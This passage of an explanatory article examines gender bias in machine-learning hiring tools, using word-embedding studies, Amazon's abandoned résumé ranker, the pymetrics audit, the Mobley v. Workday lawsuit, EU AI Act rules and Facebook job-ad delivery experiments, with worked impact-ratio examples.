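# Gender bias in machine-learning hiring software and its effect on women's share of professions

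## Where software enters hiring, and how jobs divide by gender

Hiring software helps employers and job sites find, rank and assess candidates. Much of it now uses machine learning, so its rules come from examples, such as thousands of old résumés labelled with who got the job, rather than from a programmer. Gender bias in such software means that a person's gender, or something associated with it, affects whether that person sees a vacancy or reaches an employer's shortlist. Most occupations already have more men or more women, and the examples reflect this imbalance. Software might preserve, widen or reduce the imbalance, which over time could affect how many women work as surgeons or software developers.

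### One vacancy, stage by stage

A recruiter hiring a software developer may start by asking a large language model (the type of model behind chatbots, which learns to read and write from very large amounts of text) to draft the advertisement. The recruiter then pays a social network or job site to run it. The site's software predicts which users are likely to respond and shows them the advertisement, so other people may never learn that the job exists.

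Some recruiters also search for people who have not applied. Professional networking sites rank their members in response to a recruiter's search, while job boards rank vacancies for each job seeker. Both rankings can draw on past behaviour, such as which candidates recruiters contacted and which postings people opened.

Once applications arrive, screening software extracts skills, job titles and years of experience from each résumé, scores how well they match the vacancy and ranks the applicants. A recruiter with four hundred applications might read only the top thirty. Candidates who pass this stage may then take an online test marked by software. *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026) lists online assessments and behaviour analysis among employers' tools, along with CV screening and suitability scores. Software also schedules interviews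 and sometimes rates recordings of them. Employers in a survey covered by HRreview listed video interview analysis among their uses of such tools. Machine learning has the smallest role at the offer stage. People still make the final offers, according to a study by the hiring-software vendor Willo, summarised in People Matters' *52% of recruiters use AI tools*.

Even when a person decides who gets the job offer, they can choose only among candidates who passed the earlier stages. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found automation most often in the first filtering of candidates, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. The main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, is that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on decisions "without meaningful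 human involvement". The sample was small, at just over 30 employers, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. All of them talked to the regulator voluntarily, so they are probably not the most careless employers.

### How many employers use it

Estimates of the share of employers using AI in hiring range from about a quarter to about four fifths, depending on the survey and how it defines use. SHRM (2026), an American professional body for human resources (HR) staff, found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting, more than in any other part of HR work. The survey covered more than 1,900 HR professionals (House, 2026, *The State of AI in HR in 2026*). The most common uses SHRM lists are writing job postings, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews, so the 27% probably includes some employers whose software doesn't rank applicants.

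Companies that sell résumé-writing tools report much higher numbers. Bramwell (2026), in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, describes a Resume Genius poll in which 79% of 1,000 US hiring managers said their company used AI somewhere in hiring. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports 73%, from 1,000 HR employees in March 2026. The SHRM figure looks safer, because using AI "somewhere in hiring" could mean only asking a chatbot to reword an advertisement, and because these companies gain if job seekers believe that software reads every application.

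The share of EU businesses using AI for any purpose rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to official figures on data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal. The figures cover businesses with ten or more employees, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The share knowingly using AI in hiring can only be lower, but a firm that recruits through a job board may not think of the board's ranking software as its own AI.

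The share of job seekers who encounter such software is probably higher than the share of employers who use it. SHRM found that 60% of organisations with 5,000 or more employees had adopted AI, though not only for recruiting, and large organisations receive many of the applications.

### Women's share of eight occupations

Occupational segregation is the uneven spread of women and men across occupations. An occupation is male-dominated if most of its workers are men and female-dominated if most are women, though studies often set a stricter cut-off. The table gives US figures for 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

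| Occupation | Women as a percentage of workers |
|---|---|
| Preschool and kindergarten teachers | 97.1 |
| Registered nurses | 87.3 |
| Human resources workers | 78.3 |
| Accountants and auditors | 59.1 |
| Lawyers | 42.9 |
| Surgeons | 25.9 |
| Software developers | 20.3 |
| Electricians | 3.5 |
| All occupations | 47.1 |

The figure for surgeons is the least reliable because it comes from a household survey and represents only about 73,000 people, compared with 3.5 million registered nurses. All the figures are eleven-month averages because a government shutdown stopped data collection for October. Surgeons are important here despite their small number because an experiment on online biographies made them the standard example of an occupation in which software recognises women less often than men.

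A field can also look more or less skewed depending on how finely it is divided. Women hold 27.5% of computer and mathematical jobs overall, but 50.6% of software testing jobs and 8.0% of computer network architecture jobs. In medicine, the Bureau's figures show that women make up 41.7% of physicians outside surgery, emergency medicine and radiology, well above their share of surgeons. A tool that sorts people into broad fields could therefore look unbiased while sending women and men to different jobs within each field.

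### How gender gets into a model

The most obvious way for hiring software to become biased is by learning from past hiring decisions. To train a résumé screener, a developer needs résumés labelled with the correct answers, and the easiest answers to get are recruiters' past decisions about whom to interview. Training adjusts the model until its scores match those answers as closely as possible. If the recruiters marked women down, as field experiments show that some do in some occupations, a model that marks women down will match the answers better than a fair one. Amazon abandoned a résumé ranker that had learned in this way from mostly male applicants. Even if recruiters are fair, a tool that scores applicants by their similarity to current staff will favour traits common among those staff. Where four in five software developers are men, these include traits that indicate an applicant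 is a man.

The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) describes a loop in which biased output becomes part of the data for the next model. Seo and Chung's *When AI Met Gender* also warns of a self-reinforcing cycle. These are arguments about a mechanism, and they don't establish how much it changes women's share of a profession.

Deleting gender from the application does not prevent this, because other details can act as proxies that reveal it, such as attendance at a women's college or membership of a women's football team. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) borrow a distinction from earlier work on fairness between direct discrimination, which uses gender itself, and indirect discrimination, which uses things that correlate with gender and leads to unequal treatment, whether or not anyone intends it.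 A proxy does little harm by itself, but when the answers a model imitates differ by gender, the proxy helps the model reproduce that difference.

Finally, gender can enter through ordinary text, before the developer has collected any résumés. Software cannot calculate with words directly, so it converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that similar words get similar lists. GloVe, a widely used embedding method from 2014, derives these numbers from counts of which words appear within ten words of each other across a very large body of text. "Nurse" appears in much the same surroundings as "she" and "her", so the software associates nurses with women without anyone programming it to.

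To measure how close two words are, researchers treat each list as an arrow in space and take the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows. A cosine of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers per word, with "he" at (1, 0), "she" at (0, 1) and "nurse" at (3, 4). The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is then 4/5, or 0.8, and with "he" 3/5, or 0.6, so "nurse" is closer to "she" by 0.2. Real embeddings of the period had around 300 numbers per word, but the arithmetic is the same.

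Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this to a public embedding of words from Google News. They subtracted the numbers for "he" from those for "she", which gives a direction in the space, and checked how far each occupation lay along it. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the "he" end. Ten US crowd workers then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their ratings and the embedding was 0.51, where 1 means identical orderings. Bolukbasi and colleagues call that strong, though "moderate" seems more accurate. They also used the embedding to generate 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y". At least half of the crowd workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of them, including "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon".

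Simple word counts would have missed some of these associations. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in print than "female nurse" because writers mention a nurse's gender when it is unusual. The embedding still places "nurse" closer to the female words because it draws on all the surrounding words, not just the adjacent one.

In the word embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of the three words has a gender by definition. They removed the gender direction from the embedding, measured again, and attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. In a screener built on such an embedding, softball could therefore act as a proxy for gender and slightly raise a candidate's rating for a receptionist job, even with every name and pronoun removed from the résumé.

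A year later, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), compared an embedding with the labour market itself. They used a GloVe embedding of 840 billion words of web text. For each occupation word *w*, a set *A* of female words and a set *B* of male words, they calculated

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = [mean cos(*w*, *a*) − mean cos(*w*, *b*)] / standard deviation of cos(*w*, *x*)

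where *a* runs over the female words, *b* over the male words and *x* over both. This is the lean of "nurse" from the small example, averaged over several words and divided by the spread of the cosines so that occupations are comparable. The reason for using sets, which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) set out in an early draft, is that most words have several meanings and any single pair gives a noisy answer.

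The embedding was not trained on employment statistics, yet across 50 occupations this score had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of US workers in 2015. The shares come from that year's edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics table above. The squared correlation is 0.81, so a straight line accounts for about four fifths of the variation between occupations.

Neither study tested a hiring tool, and Caliskan and colleagues mention résumé screening only as a possible danger. Older embeddings such as GloVe give a word the same numbers wherever it appears. Newer ones change a word's numbers with its context, as *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) explains. Today's language models also go through post-training, a later stage of training that shapes their behaviour and often includes efforts to reduce bias. The 0.90 figure shows that software can absorb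 occupational segregation from text, but it does not show what current software does with that information.

### Reflect, amplify, reverse

The 0.90 correlation also doesn't show whether the embedding exaggerates the gender differences between occupations, because doubling every occupation's score would leave the correlation unchanged. Claiming that software is more biased than the world, or equally biased, requires comparing the same quantity in both and stating what that quantity is.

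The reference point for judging gender bias in hiring software is usually the qualified applicants, the present workforce or the choices of human recruiters. The software reflects bias if its results are as skewed by gender as the reference point, amplifies it if they are more skewed in the same direction, and reverses it if they are skewed in the opposite direction. Other fields use other reference points. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), for example, cites work on image recognition in which models amplified the gender bias in their training data.

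Whether a screening tool amplifies a gender skew or only reflects it can depend on the group with which its shortlist is compared. In an invented example, 30 women and 70 men, all qualified, apply to be software developers, and the tool shortlists 4 of the women and 16 of the men. Women are 30% of the applicants but 20% of the shortlist, so the tool amplifies the skew relative to the applicants, selecting 13% of the women and 23% of the men. But women are also 20% of the company's current developers, so relative to that workforce the same shortlist only reflects the skew. To reverse the skew under either comparison, the tool would have had to pick mostly women, such as 12 of the 20.

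If the company's own recruiters would have shortlisted 3 women and 17 men from the same hundred applications, the tool is less skewed than the people it replaces, but it still treats the women who applied worse than the men. A vendor's claim that the tool is less skewed than recruiters and a rejected woman's complaint that it favors men could therefore both be true.

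## Screening tools used on real applicants

### Amazon's résumé ranker

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to read job applicants' résumés and rate each applicant from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project in a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on anonymous accounts from five people who knew about it. About a dozen people in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

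By 2015 Amazon knew that its ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing various kinds of code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, including "executed" and "captured".

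Amazon edited the programs to treat "women's" and the college names as neutral. According to Dastin's sources, this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates in other ways that might discriminate. Anyone looking for proxies for gender would search for "women's", but few people would think to check a verb like "captured".

The shortage of women in the training data, which Dastin blames for the bias, can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired a tenth of each group. The word "women's" would be as common among the people hired as among those rejected, so nothing in the data would lead a model trained to tell the two groups apart to penalise it. The penalty is easier to explain by one of the routes described earlier, either past decisions that went against women or a model that scored applicants by their resemblance to a mostly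 male staff.

Dastin does not specify what the models had to predict, so either is possible. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, blames the resemblance to existing staff. Goodman writes that few Amazon engineers had "presumably" attended the women's colleges, which is a reasonable guess.

Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company did so because it could not rule out further discrimination. Dastin's sources gave a broader account, in which executives had lost hope in the project and the models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with almost random results. Such poor performance would have been reason enough to drop the tool even if it had treated women fairly.

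The phrase "stopped using" also implies that Amazon had used the tool, which the original report left open. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. These statements could both be true if Amazon meant "evaluate" narrowly, but it did not elaborate.

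There is decent evidence that Amazon built a ranker that penalised signs that an applicant was a woman. Five people described it, and the company disputed how recruiters had used the tool but declined to comment on its technical problems. There is no evidence of how many women lost an interview because of it, or of whether Amazon's recruiters would have treated the same women better. Dastin gives no scores and no count of the women and men near the top of the rankings. The near-random results don't show how women ranked either, because a ranking can be useless at finding good engineers and still put men first.

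### Measuring a gap in selection

To find out how much a tool disadvantages women, an auditor needs to know what share of the women and what share of the men it selects. The impact ratio compares the two by dividing one group's selection rate by the rate of whichever group the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

In the earlier invented example, a tool shortlisted 4 of 30 women and 16 of 70 men for a software developer job, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.58. Under the four-fifths rule in its guidance, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

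A low ratio can also arise by chance, especially with few applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore follow the EEOC in requiring a statistically significant gap as well, which they check with a standard test:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. The gap is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. For the developer job *z* is −1.09, so the shortlist fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, *z* would be −3.45.

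A selection gap that meets both conditions is known as adverse impact. Showing it requires large numbers of applicants, but the most male-dominated jobs tend to attract few women. A tool could select women for such jobs at half the rate of men without any one vacancy providing clear evidence. Adverse impact does not prove that an employer broke the law. In the US it can be enough to start an investigation, but part of the legal argument is then whether a less discriminatory procedure would have met the same business need.

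### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University and two other universities applied these measures to records from pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants through online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, many of them very large. The researchers had independent control over their analysis, although pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information.

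Each applicant played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. To build a model for a job, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people already doing that job and trained the model to distinguish them from random people in its database. Such a model can learn to score men higher if most of the current staff are men and men play the games differently from women.

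Pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each of its models. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included constraints against adverse impact.

The model scored each application between 0 and 1 and recommended those that scored above 0.5. The average position received about 2,400 applications, and the models recommended 58% of them. Bommasani and colleagues treat the other 42% as rejections because a hiring manager was unlikely to look at them, but they did not have the employers' final decisions.

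The study's main findings concern race. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Every group passes the four-fifths rule at these pooled rates, and researchers at pymetrics had already published similar results. But when each position is analyzed separately, the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. Almost a third of Black applicants had applied for at least one position with adverse impact on Black people.

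The gender results, which Bommasani and colleagues put in an appendix, show much smaller gaps.

| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications recommended | 55.1% | 55.7% |
| Impact ratio, averaged across positions | 0.963 | 0.982 |
| Positions with adverse impact on this group | 17 (1.75%) | 1 (0.10%) |
| Applications from this group to those positions | 4,825 | 194 |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 1,218 | 49 |

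Both impact ratios can be below 1 because women are the less-selected group in some positions and men in others. The 1,218 missing recommendations for women equal 0.14% of women's applications. Women were 40.7% of the applicants who gave their gender as male or female. At the selection rates in the table, they would make up 40.5% of the recommended group, so the pymetrics models preserved the applicants' gender mix almost exactly. Few positions had a large gap, but nearly all of those gaps disadvantaged women.

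Missing data make this result less certain. About 52% of applicants had no recorded gender, and the percentages in the table imply that only about 970 of the 1,746 positions entered the gender comparison. Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions from the race analysis if fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. If they used a similar rule for gender, it would tend to remove positions with few applicants.

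The study breaks down its race results by occupation but not its gender results, so readers can't tell whether the 17 positions were mostly in male-dominated fields. It also has no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so the comparison is with everyone who applied, not just the qualified applicants.

The researchers also looked at gender and race together and found adverse impact on Black women in 8.5% of positions and on Black men in 9.7%. The affected positions were popular, and about half of Black women had applied for at least one that disadvantaged them, compared with 41% of Black men. A single figure for all women would not show the effect on Black women. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the gaps follow race regardless of gender.

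#### Rejection by several employers

An applicant rejected by one employer may not get an independent assessment from another if both buy their software from the same vendor. The vendor pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for more than one company, so an applicant to two companies that shared a model could receive the same score from both.

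Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of about 42%, only 3% would have been rejected for all four. Among people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, but this is only about 20 of 522 people. Few applicants encountered the same model at two employers, so most of the repeated rejections must have come from different models that weighed the same game results in similar ways.

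For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if each company decided independently. The companies probably used a mixture of human screening and software from different vendors. This is consistent with the extra repetition at pymetrics coming from a shared vendor, but the two datasets also cover different jobs and countries.

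The researchers then asked pymetrics to run 1,000 applicants through its other models, and obtained usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 models, or 11%. People who apply for jobs in a realistic range would still need about 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

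Bommasani and colleagues do not report any of these results by gender. The overall gender gaps are so small that there is little reason to think repeated rejection at pymetrics fell mainly on women. It could at a vendor whose models shared a stronger bias against women in one occupation.

### Two gaps that cancel out

The race results at pymetrics looked acceptable until the researchers analysed each position separately. Pooling positions could in principle hide even more gender bias, because a tool might favour men for some jobs and women for others. Bommasani and colleagues describe an extreme case, a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. A milder invented example, with software developers in place of doctors, shows the arithmetic.

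| Occupation | Women applying | Women selected | Men applying | Men selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 320 (40%) | 0.50, for women |
| Nurse | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 44 (22%) | 0.55, for men |
| Both together | 1,000 | 360 (36.0%) | 1,000 | 364 (36.4%) | 0.99, for women |

The tool selects women for developer jobs at half the rate of men, and men for nursing jobs at little more than half the rate of women. These differences almost disappear when the occupations are pooled. Women are 20% of applicants for developer jobs but 11% of those selected, and 80% of applicants for nursing jobs but 88% of those selected. The tool amplifies the gender skew among applicants in both occupations, and neither gap in selection rates is plausibly due to chance.

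Pooling can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the tool selected women and men at the same rates, 20% for developer jobs and 50% for nursing jobs. It would then select 44% of the women overall and 26% of the men if a larger share of the women had applied for nursing jobs, with 80% of the women and 20% of the men doing so. The men's pooled impact ratio would be 0.59, well below four-fifths.

The pooled rates at pymetrics, 55.1% for women and 55.7% for men, also have a ratio of 0.99. Only the results by position rule out the pattern in the table for pymetrics, because the average impact ratio within positions was close to 1 for both genders. Other tools may differ. Some experiments with language models find gaps that vary between occupations, and a pooled figure is least informative in that situation.

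This is a practical problem in New York City, where Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios from selection records. City guidance describes a vendor collecting records from several employers and giving them to the auditor. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the official worked example then appears to merge all the data without separating it by position or employer. An audit done this way would give the invented tool an impact ratio of 0.99 for women.

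They recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position. That is closer to the federal guidelines, which apply to one job at a time, but many positions would have too few women or men for a reliable test. Grouping similar jobs would provide larger samples but could hide gaps again. In the pymetrics data, even grouping positions into broad occupational fields hid nearly all the adverse impact by race.

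Employers also have some discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research that calls the result "null compliance". If a company has published no audit, an outsider may not know whether it broke the law or decided that the law doesn't apply. Published audits are therefore unlikely to be a fair sample of the tools in use, since an employer that expects a bad audit has more reason to decide that it is exempt.

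New York City can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day under its law on automated hiring tools, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit that criticized the law's enforcement.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US lawsuit over screening software initially concerned race, age and disability, and later came to include women. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and got none of them. His *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed in February 2024 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, alleges discrimination by race, age and disability but not by sex.

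In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Judge Rita Lin allowed the late change. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the sex discrimination claims under both federal and California law have survived Workday's attempts to have them dismissed. The case now concerns race, sex, age and disability.

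The surviving claims rest on disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), which relays Reuters reporting in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing staff and so repeats their biases. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

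The age claim is furthest along. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join it as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring claims on behalf of much larger classes. Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

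Workday mainly argues that it sells software and makes no hiring decisions. The dispute concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants a recruiter might want to contact. Each customer chooses whether to switch them on.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled at least one of these features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reason not to attribute every rejection to the software, but it does not test for bias because it does not compare selection rates for women and men, or for any other groups.

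The court has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, including women. According to Bot Mutiny, the November filings do not establish which applicants the software scored. Workday's own bias-testing data may include useful figures, but they could stay private. In June 2026 Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects the data, so Workday does not have to give it to the plaintiffs. Rulings on job advertising don't fill this gap because they concern who sees a vacancy, not who passes screening.

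Federal support for such cases has also become less certain. The EEOC backed Mobley earlier in the lawsuit and cited its own guidance on measuring adverse impact from hiring algorithms, but that guidance has since disappeared, as noted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. President Trump questioned disparate-impact liability as a whole in a 2025 executive order. Bommasani and colleagues consider the order's effect on employment law unclear.

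Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills.

### Hiring tools under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates hiring software without requiring proof that a particular tool discriminates. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, and Annex III lists recruitment among the uses that are high-risk by default. The entry covers software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates, so it applies to most of the tools an applicant might encounter before an interview. Companies that supply and use high-risk tools have extra duties, including risk management, checks on the data and human oversight. The label does not mean that the EU has banned the tools or found them biased.

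Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The duties did not change. Rules that require companies to tell people when they are interacting with AI took effect in August 2026 as planned.

In June, the European Parliament had adopted the package containing the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly bought itself more time. The delay allows European employers to screen applicants' résumés with software for at least another year without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements.

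## Job advertising, recruiter search and job recommendations

Before any screening tool scores an application, other software has often influenced who applies or hears from a recruiter in the first place.

### How an advertisement finds its audience

An employer advertising on Facebook writes the advertisement, describes the people who may see it, sets a budget and picks a goal, such as views or clicks. Each time someone in that audience opens a page with room for an advertisement, Facebook runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest bid doesn't always win. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) quotes Facebook's explanation that the winner has the highest "total value", which combines the bid, the rate at which Facebook expects people to act on the advertisement, and the advertisement's quality and relevance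 to the user.

The employer can target men and women equally and still reach mostly men, for two reasons. The invented auctions below simplify an ad's total value to its bid per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. The employer always bids $1 per click.

| Situation | Viewer | Predicted chance of a click | Value of the job advertisement | Value of the best rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
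| Rivals pay more for women | Man | 2% | 2.0 cents | 1.5 cents | Employer |
| Rivals pay more for women | Woman | 2% | 2.0 cents | 2.5 cents | Rival |
| Lower prediction for women | Man | 2% | 2.0 cents | 1.5 cents | Employer |
| Lower prediction for women | Woman | 1% | 1.0 cent | 1.5 cents | Rival |

The employer loses the auction to show a woman its ad in the first situation because another advertiser, such as a shop, bids more to reach her, and in the second because the platform predicts that she will ignore the job. Rivals' bids vary from one auction to the next, so the ad usually reaches an audience skewed towards men rather than one with no women.

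### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found a gender skew in who saw a job-related advertisement, which they attribute mainly to price. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and ran the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries. It read "Information about STEM careers" and targeted all adults. The website bid at most 20 cents per click, but later raised the limit in 29 countries where too few people had seen the advertisement.

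Men received about 2.53 million views, 28% more than the 1.98 million women received. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more.

Lambrecht and Tucker considered other explanations before price. Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it (0.167% against 0.131% on average), so a system that had learned from their clicks should have favoured women. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached did not vary significantly with a country's record on women's employment, education or legal equality, which suggests that the system had not learned local prejudice.

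Facebook then published suggested bids for each age group and gender. The average suggestion was 45 cents per click, and suggestions were about 5 cents higher for women, with a larger difference between the ages of 25 and 44. The website set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it probably lost more of the auctions for women. This is consistent with it paying about 12 cents per click for both genders, because an advertiser pays nothing for an auction it loses, so the average excludes the most expensive auctions.

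Other advertisers may have good commercial reasons to pay more to reach women. In separate data from an online retailer, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men who clicked to put something in their shopping basket. Shops competing for these customers can push a job advertisement off women's screens without any interest in who gets the job. Tucker told Scientific American, in *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, that the same problem would affect advertisements for housing, insurance or banking jobs.

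Lambrecht and Tucker could not observe the auctions and call their evidence on price suggestive. Ali and colleagues found more direct support by running identical Facebook advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% men at the lowest budgets and less than 45% men at the highest, presumably because a larger budget can win more of the expensive auctions. Among advertisements aimed at all US users, the correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88. An employer with little to spend may therefore reach a more male audience without choosing to.

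Lambrecht and Tucker also ran one small US campaign on each of three other platforms. Women received 44% of the views on Twitter, 41% on Google's display network (excluding people of unknown gender) and only 14% on Instagram. Instagram was the only platform where men clicked more often than women, at about twice the rate, so predicted clicks may have added to the effect of price there.

Facebook's rules against discrimination, meant to stop employers from hiding jobs from women, also blocked the obvious remedy of paying for a second campaign to reach more women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns by gender, Facebook rejected them because the rules prevented advertisers from excluding either gender from a job advertisement.

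### What the platform predicts from the advertisement

Price cannot explain why different jobs reach different audiences. If it simply cost more to show advertisements to women, every job advertisement with the same budget should lose women to about the same extent. Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook with clicks as the goal. The advertisements ran at the same time with the same target audience and budget, so they all faced the same competition. Lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90% men, while the audience was 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs and more than 65% women for janitor jobs.

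Facebook might have learned this from the first people to click, or it might have predicted it from the advertisement itself. To find out which, Ali and colleagues ran advertisements about bodybuilding and cosmetics, and the audiences differed by gender from the start. When the researchers swapped the advertisements' pictures after six and a half hours, the gender mix reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

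The researchers then made the pictures in ads 98% transparent, so that a person saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. Among US users, ads with nearly invisible pictures of stereotypically masculine subjects reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for feminine subjects. The visible versions had almost the same results. Since users couldn't have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically and using the result to choose who saw the ads.

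These predictions could be accurate on average. Perhaps few women would click on an advertisement for lumber work, so showing it mostly to men would get the employer more clicks for its money. But a woman who wants the job is still less likely to hear of it. The platform could also argue that more men are qualified for such work, and the experiment with eleven jobs cannot rule that out.

### Jobs with the same requirements

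In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) accounted for qualifications by advertising jobs in pairs. The two jobs in each pair required similar skills, but one was with an employer or in an industry that had a larger share of women. If a platform delivered ads based only on qualifications, both ads should reach about the same mix of men and women.

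| Job | Advertiser with fewer women | Advertiser with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% women) | Instacart (over 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19%) | Netflix (35%) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9%) | Reeds Jewelers (62%) |

The percentages cover different groups of workers. Nvidia's covers all its employees, Netflix's covers technical staff, and the figures for sales associates cover car dealerships and jewellery stores in general. Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, although the advertisements ran in North Carolina. These differences probably don't matter much, because the contrasts are large.

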